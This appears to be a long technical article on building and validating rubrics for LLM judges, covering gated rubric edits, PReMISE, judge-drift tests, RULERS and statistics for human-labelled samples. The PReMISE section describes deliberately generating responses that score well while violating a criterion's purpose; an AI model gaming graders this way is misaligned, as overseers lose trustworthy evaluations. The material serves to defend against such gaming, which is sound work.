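The credit-based gate failed because each environment had only one unforeseen omission. To keep the test fair, the researchers ignored a report's own label when deciding which rubric would grade it. No other labelled report had an omission of that kind, so the open check appeared to catch nothing that the other checks missed. A team that has such a label can use it, but will face the same problem with any rare flaw missing from its sample. The paper recommends at least two labelled examples of each such flaw.

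The combined gate kept nine of the ten runs within five percentage points of where they started. In the other run, Sonnet had rewritten the open check so heavily that the software comparing old and new wording treated it as a new check. Because the freeze kept the original, the rubric ended up with both versions, and some correct reports failed the new one.

On RAGTruth, the combined gate kept the share of faithful responses that passed at 71.4%. On SummEdits, it recovered only about half the loss, ending at 68.6%. Much of what the rubric gained from the labels there was in clauses added to existing checks, and freezing whole checks only partly protected those clauses.

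In one RAGTruth run, the credit-based gate improved the rubric as well as preventing damage. It accepted some of Opus's rewrites and refused others, and the share of faithful responses that passed rose from 71.4% to 85.7%, with slightly more hallucinations caught. The combined gate missed this improvement because it had frozen all ten checks. This is one good result among many combinations, so luck may have helped, but it suggests that a reviewing model can propose useful changes if labels are used to decide which to keep.

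### Editing a rubric from human preferences

A team without pass/fail labels may have pairs of responses in which people marked the one they preferred. Roy and colleagues built their PReMISE framework to write and repair rubrics from such pairs. One kind of repair removes criteria, and the other rewrites them.

The removal step scores both responses in each pair on every criterion and keeps a criterion only if the preferred response usually scores higher. A length criterion, for example, may give the two responses different scores in many pairs but favour the preferred one only half the time, so it would be removed. Choosing criteria this way raised the judges' accuracy at picking the preferred response in new pairs from 65.0% to 68.6%.

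The judges did just as well without a rubric. In the five combinations of judge and prompt where the no-rubric comparison worked properly, accuracy averaged 68.7% with no rubric and 68.5% with the repaired one. The repair therefore seems to have removed criteria that were misleading the judges, without adding much new information about people's preferences.

The rewriting step looks for criteria that a response can satisfy without serving their purpose. One model writes responses meant to score highly while violating a criterion's purpose, a judge scores them, and another model checks whether the high-scoring responses do violate it. A repair model then edits the criterion using seven fixed kinds of edit, such as capping the score when a response has a fatal flaw. For a criterion that rewards good organisation, one edit tells the judge not to reward bullet lists or headings that add no content.

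PReMISE keeps an edit only if fewer exploits succeed on held-out tests and the judges' reliability stays within a set tolerance. In the stricter setting, which allowed no loss of agreement on those tests, the share of exploit attempts that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. Accuracy at picking the preferred response barely changed, at 64.9%. The exploit figures are approximate because a model identified the violations. People checked 42 responses and agreed with 16 of the 22 that the model had flagged.

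The fixed list and the held-out tests would also suit a label-based process, since they stop a model from making arbitrary additions. But preferences are a poor substitute for the shop's specification. Someone comparing two answers about the earbuds might prefer the confident "Yes" to one that mentions the hygiene rule. If enough people did, PReMISE would drop a criterion that rewarded mentioning it. Roy and colleagues say their method isn't meant for rules that should override preferences, such as hard policy constraints, and a returns policy is such a rule.

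### A change procedure for the shop

If the shop's staff ask a model to review their frozen rubric, they can accept or reject each revision it proposes separately.

1. Record where each check and exception came from: the specification, a person's decision, labelled answers or a model. Require a person's approval for any edit to text that didn't come from a model.
2. Give the model the specification and some labelled answers along with the rubric. Ask for separate changes, each naming the check it would replace and the words of the specification that support it.
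3. Have a colleague who doesn't know the failure rates decide on the wording, as for changes that people propose.
4. Have the judge grade the labelled answers with each change that remains. Refuse an addition that fails an acceptable answer or a deletion that loses a unique catch, unless the label proves to be wrong. Recalculate credit and blame after every accepted change.
5. Grade a separate set of labelled answers with the old and new versions, and compare correct passed and flawed caught.
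6. Log the accepted changes and the refused ones.

Requiring the model to name the check it is replacing avoids the mix-up that let Sonnet's rewritten check through.

Suppose the model proposes three changes. The first replaces "by a light inference" in check 1 with "explicitly". The colleague rejects it because the specification allows light inferences. The second adds a check that every answer explains how to start a return. The specification doesn't require that explanation, and the labelled answers would also have revealed the problem, since 11 of the 30 acceptable ones don't include it.

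The remaining proposal is to check for any other line in the documents that would change the answer. The model suggests it after seeing that the staff labelled the earbuds answer flawed. The colleague accepts it because the documents don't support promising 30 days for a return that another line rules out.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that each review record include the versions of the grader and rubric, the pass threshold, the output, the human label and the evidence behind the decision. Without these details, a team can't tell whether a change in results came from a new model, different data or a new scoring rule. The shop's log entry might look like this, with invented counts.

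| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Rubric 4 to rubric 5 |
| Change | Add check 4: "Does the answer allow for every other line in the documents that would change it? Answer Yes if there is no such line." |
| Prompted by | Answer about opened earbuds, labelled flawed: it applies the 30-day rule and ignores the hygiene rule |
| Source in the specification | The documents must support every claim a user would act on |
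| Not required | Mentioning lines that make no difference to the answer |
| Proposed by | Model, from labelled answers |
| Approved by | Returns manager, who had not seen the failure rates |
| Judge and pass rule | Same judge version before and after; every check must pass |
| Labelled answers used to decide | 30 acceptable, 10 flawed |
| Correct passed | 27 of 30 before, 27 of 30 after |
| Flawed caught | 7 of 10 before, 9 of 10 after |
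| Check 4 alone | Credit 3, blame 0, unique catches 2 |
| Separate labelled set | Correct passed 18 of 20 before and after; flawed caught 7 of 10 before, 8 of 10 after |
| Refused in the same review | "Explicitly" in check 1; a check on how to start a return |
| Protection | No automated edits to check 4 |

Check 4 failed four of the flawed answers used for the decision. It was the only check to fail two of them, and one other check also failed each of the remaining two, so check 4 gets a credit of 3. If a later review proposes deleting the check as vague, the staff can look up the two answers that only check 4 failed and see which flaws the rubric would no longer catch. If someone decides that either answer was acceptable, they can also use the entry to find which decision to reopen.

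## Testing whether the judge applies a fixed rubric as written

The shop has frozen rubric 5, but the judge may still not apply it as written. Hong and colleagues call it rubric execution drift when a judge's reading of the same criteria shifts with the phrasing, their order, the output format or the judge model. A judge can also misread a rubric the same way every time, for example by grading answers on its own standard of helpfulness.

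The shop can look for both problems by changing one part of the judge's input and comparing its verdicts before and after. Most of these tests need no human labels. For example, if the judge outputs Yes both when asked whether an answer contains an invented step and when asked whether it contains none, the staff can tell without checking the answer that one verdict is wrong.

Testers should first have the judge grade the same answers twice with nothing changed, because its scores can differ between identical runs. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, GPT-5.4 gave summaries the same score on a second run only 86% of the time, even with its randomness setting at zero. If a reworded rubric changed 14% of those scores, the difference would be ordinary noise.

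The test answers should also be easy to judge, since a judge may give inconsistent verdicts on a borderline case even if it interprets the check correctly. Suppose a customer's unopened keyboard arrived on 3 March, and the shop's documents list keyboards under electronics. The assistant says, "You have 30 days from delivery, until 2 April."

### Reversing the criterion

In the first test, the staff rewrite a check as its exact negation and see whether the judge's answer reverses. In Check 3, the judge decides whether an answer is free of invented steps, exceptions and options that a user would act on. The negation is "Does the answer contain at least one invented step, exception or option that a user would act on?" For the keyboard answer, the judge should return Yes for the original and No for the negation. If it often returns Yes for both, it may be approving answers it favors, regardless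 of the question.

The negation has to be exact. In Check 2, the judge decides whether every date, amount and condition a user would act on agrees with the documents, so in the negated version it should decide whether at least one disagrees. If the staff wrote "every one disagrees" instead, the judge should give No to both versions when an answer has a correct date and a wrong amount.

Even a good judge won't reverse its answer every time. If it answers each version correctly with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, it reverses its answer with probability

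*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

A judge that is right 90% of the time would reverse 82% of its answers, and one that guesses at random would reverse half.

The Qwen2.5-7B judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested gave opposite verdicts on a criterion and its reversal in only 16.8% of cases for responses from Gemma and 32.2% for those from Llama, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. In most of the other cases, it said that the response violated both (82.4% of all cases for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama). It almost never said that a response satisfied both, so it seems to have been strongly biased toward answering "violated".

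Some of these double-violation verdicts may have been correct. The researchers inspected the reversed criteria by hand, but an opposite is not always a negation. If a criterion requires a response to recommend a hospital visit and the reversed one requires it to advise against one, a response that never mentions hospitals violates both.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, without the response. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each of the two verdicts) was 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. This result doesn't by itself show that the judge misapplies the rubric, because some criteria are harder to meet than others and a classifier can learn which ones from their wording. The reversal test is more informative because it compares verdicts on the same response.

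No published study seems to have run this test on a current frontier judge.

### Reversing the output

The staff can also keep the check and change the answer. If they replace "2 April" with "12 April" in the keyboard answer, the judge's reply to check 2 should change from Yes to No. They should also make a harmless edit, such as replacing "You have" with "You've got", and confirm that the reply stays the same, because a judge that replies No to every edited answer would also pass the first test.

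Bagaria and colleagues had another small model, Mistral-7B, write two responses for each of 493 medical criteria, one meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. The Qwen judge gave the expected verdicts on both responses in 37.7% of cases, gave both the same verdict in 44.4%, and reversed the expected verdicts in 17.8%.

A judge that ignored the responses would get at most about 25% of the pairs right, and would get as many backwards. The Qwen judge's scores therefore depended on the responses, but only weakly. Part of the reason may be that Mistral, which wrote each response from scratch, did not always produce the intended contrast. Changing a single date in an existing answer avoids this problem.

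### Giving a familiar name an unfamiliar definition

Rubrics often give ordinary words a special meaning. The shop's staff decided that assigning a product to a category is not a light inference if the category determines whether the shop takes the product back. Most people would call the step from earbuds to electronics a light inference, and a judge that has learned ordinary usage may apply that meaning instead of the rubric's.

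To test this, the staff can write two versions of check 1 with the same definition, one that keeps the name "light inference" and one that calls it a "type A step". The judge then grades the same dozen answers, all of which depend on a product's category, with each version. If it passes them under the familiar name but fails them under the new one, it is following the familiar name instead of the definition, and the shop should use the new name.

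Political scientists have the same problem with codebooks, the documents that define categories for people who label texts. Halterman and Keith (2024) point out in *Codebook LLMs* that one project counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while another excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. A model that applies its own definition of a protest can't label texts correctly for both projects. In a codebook on violence in Pakistan, a clash with the police doesn't count as a riot, so a mob that beats officers during a raid on a gambling den belongs under "violent political demonstration".

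Halterman and Keith found that open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters had limited success in following such codebooks from the prompt alone. Training the models on human-coded examples improved performance by up to 55%, but a later experiment on the same three codebooks suggests that the trained models had not learned to follow the codebooks.

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (November 2026) moved every codebook definition to a different label. For example, the definition of a riot might appear under the label "assassination". A model that followed the codebook would then label a riot "assassination", while one that followed the usual meaning of the words would label it "riot". The table gives the results for Mistral-7B, averaged over ten rearrangements.

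| Codebook | Labels | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original label | Expected from guessing any one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests in the US | 8 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 12.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9% | 20.9% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.2% | 30.3% | 2.0% |

The model followed the moved definitions about as often as it would have by guessing. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the audit, did better on two codebooks in a smaller run with one rearrangement. It followed the moved definitions for 24.5% of texts on protests and on violence, but for none of the manifesto sentences. It kept the original label about half the time on all three codebooks.

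This is a harsh test, because a definition of a riot under the heading "assassination" looks like a printing error that a sensible reader might ignore. The shop's definition only narrows the ordinary meaning of "light inference", and the audit didn't test that kind of change. The audit's largest model is also much weaker than current judges.

The audit also suggests that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a judge is following its rubric more closely. Training on human labels mostly taught two models to reproduce past labels. It improved their accuracy under the normal codebooks in all six combinations of model and codebook, but made them clearly better at following the moved definitions in only one. It also made them more likely to keep the original labels after the definitions moved, by 5 to 29 percentage points.

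Worked examples in the prompt had a much stronger effect than definitions. Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral-7B labelled examples along with the rearranged codebook and scored its use of the new labels on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored about 0.02 when the examples kept their old labels and between 0.49 and 0.70 when their labels moved along with the definitions. If the shop's judge prompt still includes the heated-blanket answer as an example of a pass, rewriting the definition of a light inference may change very little unless the staff also update the examples.

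In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) gave judges either the name of a criterion or its full rubric. GPT-4 Turbo's scores had a correlation with human scores of 0.468 with only the name and 0.469 with the full rubric, probably because the model's own idea of a quality such as fluency was already close to the annotators'. Full rubrics helped more on two sets of stories with less common criteria, such as surprise, where the average correlation across models rose from 0.26 to 0.32 and from 0.27 to 0.34. High agreement with human scores on a common criterion is therefore poor evidence that a judge would follow an unusual one.

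### Rewording without changing the meaning

If two wordings of a check mean the same thing, the judge should give the same answer to both. The shop could reword check 1 as "Is every claim that a user would act on either in the documents or a light inference from them?" A person has to confirm that the meaning is the same. The staff's first draft used "directly imply" for "light inference", which changes the meaning, so a test that compared those two wordings would have wrongly counted differing answers as the judge's errors.

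Renumbering a scale certainly keeps its meaning. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* changed "5 = Excellent" to "1 = Excellent", reversed the rest of the scale to match, and converted the new scores back. It then compared how often these scores matched the original ones with how often the judge's scores matched when it repeated the task without the reversal.

On news summaries, the reversal lowered the rate at which Gemma-4-31B matched its own scores by about 17 percentage points, from 97.7% when nothing changed to 80.8%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by only about 4 percentage points, from 86.2% to 81.9%. The two judges look equally reliable if only the rates after the reversal are compared. On a benchmark with a ten-point scale, though, GPT-5.4's rate fell by about 16 percentage points.

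For six of the seven judges, reversing the scale did the least damage to scores for whether a summary agreed with its source, which is similar to what the shop's checks test. The seventh, GPT-5.4, had its largest loss on that criterion. The shop's checks avoid the numbering problem because their answers are yes or no. A team that needs a scale can have the judge score each output with the scale in both directions and average the results. This slightly improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and dataset, but it doubled the cost.

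### Running the tests again with a new judge

A new version of the judge may apply the rubric differently, so the shop should save its test answers and run the new version on them before switching. The figures below are invented.

| Test | Expected result | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the same answer twice | Same reply | 98% | 99% |
| Negate the check | Reply reverses | 91% | 95% |
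| Put in a wrong date or amount | Yes becomes No | 90% | 96% |
| Make a harmless edit | Same reply | 97% | 98% |
| Call a light inference a "type A step" | Same reply | 96% | 79% |
| Reword the check | Same reply | 95% | 96% |

The new judge is better on five of the six tests, and the average barely changes. But unlike the old judge, it relies on the ordinary meaning of "light inference". Before switching to the new judge, the staff should read the answers that got different results under the two names and change the name in the rubric.

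Recent judges from different companies also make different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* compares judges with human labels of whether an output met a single criterion, using 2,458 pairs of outputs and criteria. This tests how judges apply a rubric, not the quality of the rubric. The scores below are balanced accuracy.

| | Research reports | Records of coding agents |
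|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Human annotators, against the final agreed labels | 94.5% | 90.5% |

These judges are nearly as accurate as the annotators, but their errors overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. A team that replaced one judge with another of similar accuracy would therefore get mostly different mistakes.

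The judges mostly erred by accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion or by adding requirements the criterion didn't contain. GPT-5.4 tended to add requirements when it graded coding records and to accept partial evidence when it graded research reports, so whether a judge is strict or lenient can depend on what it is grading.

A judge can assess something related to a criterion instead of the criterion itself. For example, one criterion requires an assistant not to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. A user asks the assistant for a secret key, and it refuses, citing a rule that appears only in those instructions. The judge passes the response because the assistant protected the key, even though revealing the rule violates the criterion.

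These results seem to conflict with the near-agreement of the three Claude judges that Asgari and colleagues gave the same checks, but the tasks were very different. The Claude judges, which come from one family, graded short security reports on concrete facts, while the coding records averaged about 49,000 tokens (words or parts of words), with the evidence scattered through them. The shop's short answers are more like the security reports. Recent judges probably apply checks like the shop's as written most of the time, but agreement between judges can't replace the reversal and definition tests.

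Judges can also be more accurate when they score fewer criteria at once. In the agentic study, putting four or five criteria in a single request lowered every judge's accuracy on coding records, often by more than 10 percentage points, though the effect on research reports was small and mixed. *RubricEval* (2026), which tested judges on instruction following, also found that they did better when they scored one criterion at a time instead of a whole checklist, and when they reasoned explicitly. GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 still struggled with its hard cases.

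### Whether the overall verdict follows from the criteria

Some teams ask the judge for an overall verdict as well as a score on each criterion. The judge may then score every criterion sensibly and give a verdict that doesn't follow from the scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measure this by fitting a formula that predicts the verdict *o* from the scores *f*₁ to *f*ₖ:

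*o* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*f*₁ + … + *β*ₖ*f*ₖ + error.

If the scores predict the verdicts well, the errors are small. The researchers also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, and used whichever fitted better. On a benchmark with five criteria, including correctness, safety and style, the formula left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off.

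Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges departed from their own rubric. This is likely true of the worst judges, but the prompt also told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the question. A judge that gave safety more weight in a medical answer than in a poem would be following its instructions, but a single formula would predict its verdicts badly.

*TradeoffBench*, from *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), allows a cleaner test of how a judge combines criteria. The judge compares two responses on five yes/no criteria, with no rule for trading one off against another. If each response wins on a different criterion, the correct answer is that the rubric doesn't determine which is better. In one condition the judge reads the responses, and in another it sees only which response met each criterion. Mistakes in the second condition must come from how the judge combined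 the criteria, since it had no responses to misread.

The shop doesn't need this test, because the judge only answers the checks and a program applies the rule that every check must pass.

### Compiling and locking a rubric with RULERS

Hong and colleagues designed RULERS, a method for scoring texts such as essays on a human grading scale, to prevent several of these failures at once.

1. A model compiles the human rubric into a fixed package. The package contains the qualities to score (such as organisation), 20 checklist items, descriptions of the score boundaries, and rules for what evidence each item needs.
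2. The system locks the package with a hash and uses it unchanged for every text in the task.
3. The judge marks each item 0 if the text doesn't show it, 1 if it does so partly and 2 if it does so clearly. It also has to quote short passages and give the number of the sentence each one comes from.
4. A program checks that the quoted words appear in that sentence. For a quality such as tone, which no single sentence can prove, the judge gives a short diagnosis with representative passages.
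5. The program averages the marks for each quality and converts the average to the human scale. If five items get 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the text has earned 6 of 10 possible points, which is a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.
6. A statistical model learns from 200 human-scored texts how to combine these scores. The system then matches the spread of its results to the spread of the human scores. A text that ranks above 70% of the 200 gets the human score found at the same point in the human ranking.

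The researchers tested this on four datasets with four judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. RULERS scores matched human scores more closely than those of four other methods in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and judge. In the other two, both with Llama judges on summaries, a simpler checklist method did better.

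That comparison favours RULERS, because the other methods didn't use the 200 human scores. The researchers therefore applied the same correction to the other methods with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The table includes this comparison for direct scoring, in which the judge reads the original rubric and returns one number. The table's last three columns show results for RULERS with one part removed.

| Dataset | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, corrected | RULERS | No lock | No quotes | No matching of spread |
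|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| English learners' essays | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Text written from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The correction alone accounts for between a third and just over half of the improvement over direct scoring. The rest must come from the earlier steps, but it is hard to say how much each contributes. Removing any part lowered agreement on all four datasets, which suggests that they all help. However, removing the lock lowered it by only 0.02 to 0.07, about as much as the uncertainty in the measurements.

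In a test with GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also reversed the order of the rubric or paraphrased it. RULERS kept roughly the same agreement with human scores, while methods in which the judge reads the original rubric directly tended to shift more. But RULERS used about 4,800 tokens to grade an argument essay, compared with 1,400 for direct scoring.

### What the lock doesn't secure

A matching hash doesn't show whether the model compiled the rubric faithfully, so Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o compile each rubric three times and checked the results for mistakes. Only one of the 60 items for the argument essays had no support in the original rubric, and the other three datasets had no unsupported items. But the three versions of a rubric could differ substantially. For summaries, the number of items that needed a quotation from a single sentence averaged about 12 of 20, with a standard deviation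 of 7. Locking a rubric preserves whichever version the team compiled, so a person should compare that version with the specification before it is locked. They should also look for missing requirements and for items that are stricter than the original, which a count of unsupported items wouldn't reveal.

The quotations have a similar limit. Suppose the shop adapted the method so that the judge had to quote the line in the documents that supports each claim. For the earbuds answer, the judge could quote the 30-day rule for electronics. The program would find the line and accept the quotation, even though the line doesn't mention earbuds and the hygiene rule may override it.

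Adjusting the judge's scores to match human scores can even hide a bad rubric item. Suppose a compiled rubric required a counterargument when the original rubric didn't, and nearly every essay lacked one. The item would lower almost all the raw scores by the same amount, and the adjustment would add that amount back. Agreement with human scores would look fine, but the few essays with a counterargument would get credit they hadn't earned. If later essays often included one, the scores would become less accurate even though neither the rubric nor the judge had changed.

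## Drawing a human-labelled sample and measuring the judge against it

The shop can test whether its judge follows the rubric by rewording checks and editing answers, but these tests don't measure how often the verdicts are right. To measure that, people have to apply the specification to answers the judge has already graded. Suppose the judge graded 2,000 of the assistant's answers in March with rubric 5, and the staff have time to label 200 of them. The shop's figures below are hypothetical.

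### Drawing the sample

The staff should pick the 200 at random from all 2,000. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, notes that teams commonly compare a judge with experts on a convenience sample, meaning whatever was easiest to collect. If the shop labelled only answers that led to complaints, its sample would contain a far higher share of flawed answers than the assistant usually produces, and none of the flaws that customers missed.

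Labelling extra answers from among those the judge failed, where flaws are more common, also makes the judge seem to catch more flawed answers than it does, unless the counts are scaled up to the whole batch. Suppose the judge passed 1,600 answers and failed 400, and the staff label 120 of the passes and 80 of the failures. They find 9 flawed answers among the passes and 56 among the failures, so the judge seems to have caught 56 of 65, or 86%. But each labelled pass stands for about 13 answers and each labelled failure for only 5. Scaling up gives an estimated 120 flawed answers missed and 280 caught, which is a catch rate of 70%. The extra labels also add little to this estimate, because the flawed answers the judge missed are all among those it passed.

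The labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts or reasons, because a plausible explanation can sway them on a doubtful answer. If the sample mixes two versions of the assistant, they shouldn't know which version wrote which answer.

The sample must also exclude the development sample and every labelled answer the staff used to approve a rubric change. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) applies the same rule to informal tuning, such as adjusting the judge's prompt after looking over a few disagreements.

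Finally, two people should label part of the sample independently. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses, and a second labelled 100 of those without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. The shop could have two people label 60 of its 200 answers.

### Two questions for each answer

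The labellers should first say whether each answer meets the specification, and then whether it meets each check as written. The order matters because someone who has just answered four checks will probably base the overall verdict on them.

A single score can leave the cause of a disagreement unclear. *PsychoSafe* (2026) had two annotators and a judge rate 50 refusals from 1 to 5 on how well they drew on psychology. On average, the judge's ratings were 0.56 points higher than one annotator's and 0.94 points higher than the other's. The paper attributes this to the annotators comparing each refusal with psychological theory in general, while the judge considered only what was reasonable given the user's message. If so, the judge may have interpreted the rubric correctly, and the rubric may have failed to express the standard the annotators had in mind.

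With both questions answered, the shop can separate these cases by applying its pass rule to the labeller's answers to the checks. If the resulting verdict is right and the judge's is wrong, the judge misapplied a check. If the result is the same wrong verdict the judge gave, the rubric is at fault. Suppose the judge gets 24 of the 200 answers wrong.

| Error | Judge misapplied a check | Rubric gives the wrong verdict | Total |
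|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answer failed | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Flawed answer passed | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Several of the eight acceptable answers tell the customer to photograph the parcel before posting it. Check 3 counts this as an invented step, but the staff consider it as harmless as packing the item, so they need to change the check. Most of the nine flawed answers contain a wrong date or amount that the judge accepted. Check 2 already covers these errors, so the shop needs a better judge or a clearer prompt.

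The staff should also read some answers on which the judge's verdict was right, because two errors may have cancelled out. They should check the final labels as well as the individual items. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) validates the final labels behind its main results because a judge can get most of its small decisions right and still combine them wrongly.

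### Agreement, kappa and the two error rates

The 200 verdicts under the specification look like this.

| Staff's verdict | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 148 | 12 | 160 |
| Flawed | 12 | 28 | 40 |

The judge agrees with the staff on 148 + 28 = 176 answers, or 88%.

Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

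The staff and the judge each pass 80% of the answers. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass an answer 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.625.

Suppose that, of the 60 answers two staff members labelled, both accepted 45, both rejected 9, and each accepted three that the other rejected. Their agreement is 90% and their kappa is 0.69, so the judge agrees with the staff almost as well as the staff agree with each other. If their kappa had been 0.3, the shop would have needed to clarify the specification before blaming the judge.

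The judge passed 148 of the 160 correct answers (92.5%), but it caught only 28 of the 40 flawed ones (70%) and passed the other 12.

The second rate is also much less certain, because it comes from 40 answers. For small samples of yes/no results, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval. With an observed share *p* from *n* answers and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

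The judge caught 28 of the 40 flawed answers, which gives an interval of about 55% to 82% for its catch rate. So it could be missing fewer than a fifth of flawed answers or nearly half of them. The interval for the share of correct answers it passes is 87% to 96%.

### When most of the labelled answers are flawed

Suppose the shop had built its labelled set by planting errors and ended up with 40 acceptable answers and 160 flawed ones. The same judge, with the same two rates, would pass 37 of the 40 and fail 112 of the 160. Its accuracy would drop from 88% to 74.5%, while a judge that failed every answer without reading it would score 80%, so a shop choosing by accuracy would pick the second judge. Kappa would also be misleading, because it would drop from 0.625 to 0.44 although the judge hadn't changed.

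Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers passed and the share of flawed answers caught, avoids this. It is 81% for the shop's judge on both sets, and 50% for any judge that gives every answer the same verdict. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing between judges. In one of the paper's examples, 83 of 1,000 responses violate a policy. Judge A catches 63 violations and wrongly flags 133 acceptable responses, while judge B catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. Judge B has the higher accuracy, at 90% to A's 85%, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, at 81% to B's 75%.

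They argue for balanced accuracy because a judge that scores higher on it shrinks real differences between models less. If two versions of the assistant differ by 10 points in their share of acceptable answers, the judge's pass rates will differ on average by 10 × (share of correct answers passed + share of flawed answers caught − 1). For the shop's judge the multiplier is 0.625, so a real gain of 10 points looks like 6.25. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy led to the best judge for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy.

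Balanced accuracy treats the two errors as equally serious, which they may not be. The shop's staff spend a few minutes reviewing a wrongly failed answer, but a wrongly passed one can cost a customer a refund. The staff should still look at both rates.

Rare flaws cause the same problem in the other direction. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could replace people in checking sentence pairs, 5.5% of which were flawed. A panel of models hardly ever called a pair flawed, so it looked accurate, agreeing with the human majority on 94.9% of pairs, but it found only 11% of the flawed ones. A single person agreed with the majority less often, on 86.9% of pairs, but found 47% of the flawed ones.

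### Correcting the pass rate

In April the shop releases a new version of the assistant, and the judge passes 86% of its 2,000 answers. The staff want to know how many were really acceptable, but they only have labels from March.

Let *θ* be the true share of acceptable answers. The judge passes most of the acceptable answers and some of the flawed ones, so on average

observed pass rate = correct passed × *θ* + (1 − flawed caught) × (1 − *θ*).

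Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (observed pass rate + flawed caught − 1) / (correct passed + flawed caught − 1).

For April, this is (0.86 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.925 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.625, or 89.6%.

The observed pass rate is too low because so many answers are acceptable. The judge wrongly fails 7.5% of these, which removes 6.7 points from the pass rate, and wrongly passes 30% of the few flawed answers, which adds only 3.1 points. The two errors balance when 80% of answers are acceptable, as in March. Below 80%, the observed rate would be too high.

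Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take this correction from a 1978 method for medical screening tests and add an interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Write *p* for the observed pass rate over *n* answers, *C* for correct passed measured on *m* acceptable answers, and *F* for flawed caught measured on *k* flawed ones. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

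[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *θ*² *C*(1 − *C*)/*m* + (1 − *θ*)² *F*(1 − *F*)/*k*] / (*C* + *F* − 1)².

The three terms in the brackets come from the judged answers, the labelled acceptable answers and the labelled flawed ones. Dividing by (*C* + *F* − 1)² magnifies all three, so a judge close to guessing would make the interval too wide to be useful.

With a small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues use, the shop's 95% interval runs from about 83% to 97%. If the staff had treated the judge's verdicts as true, they would have reported an interval of 84.5% to 87.5%, which looks far more precise but excludes the corrected figure. Having the judge grade more answers would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels. About three quarters of it comes from the "correct passed" rate, because that rate applies to nearly 90% of the answers, even though it has the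 narrower interval.

The correction assumes that the judge's two rates are the same in April as in March, which may not be true if the new assistant makes subtler mistakes. If the flawed-caught rate had dropped to 55%, the corrected pass rate would be 86.3% instead of 89.6%. The formula can also give impossible results, such as correcting an observed pass rate of 95% to 104%. The method caps this at 100%, but the staff should still take it as a sign that one of the rates is wrong.

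### Prediction-powered inference

If the staff can label some of April's answers, they don't need to assume that March's error rates still hold. Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's verdicts on a whole batch with human labels on a random part of it. For a pass rate, the estimate is

staff's pass rate in the sample + *w* × (judge's pass rate in the batch − judge's pass rate in the sample).

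Suppose the staff label 200 random answers from April and accept 88% of them. The judge passes 84% of the same 200 and 86% of the whole batch, so the sample was probably a little worse than the batch. With *w* = 1, the estimate is 88 + (86 − 84) = 90%, and with *w* = 0.5 it is 89%. If the judge is too strict or too lenient, its pass rate shifts in both the batch and the sample, so the bias cancels. A later version of the method chooses *w* from the labelled data, near 1 for an accurate judge and near 0 for one whose verdicts don't help predict the human labels.

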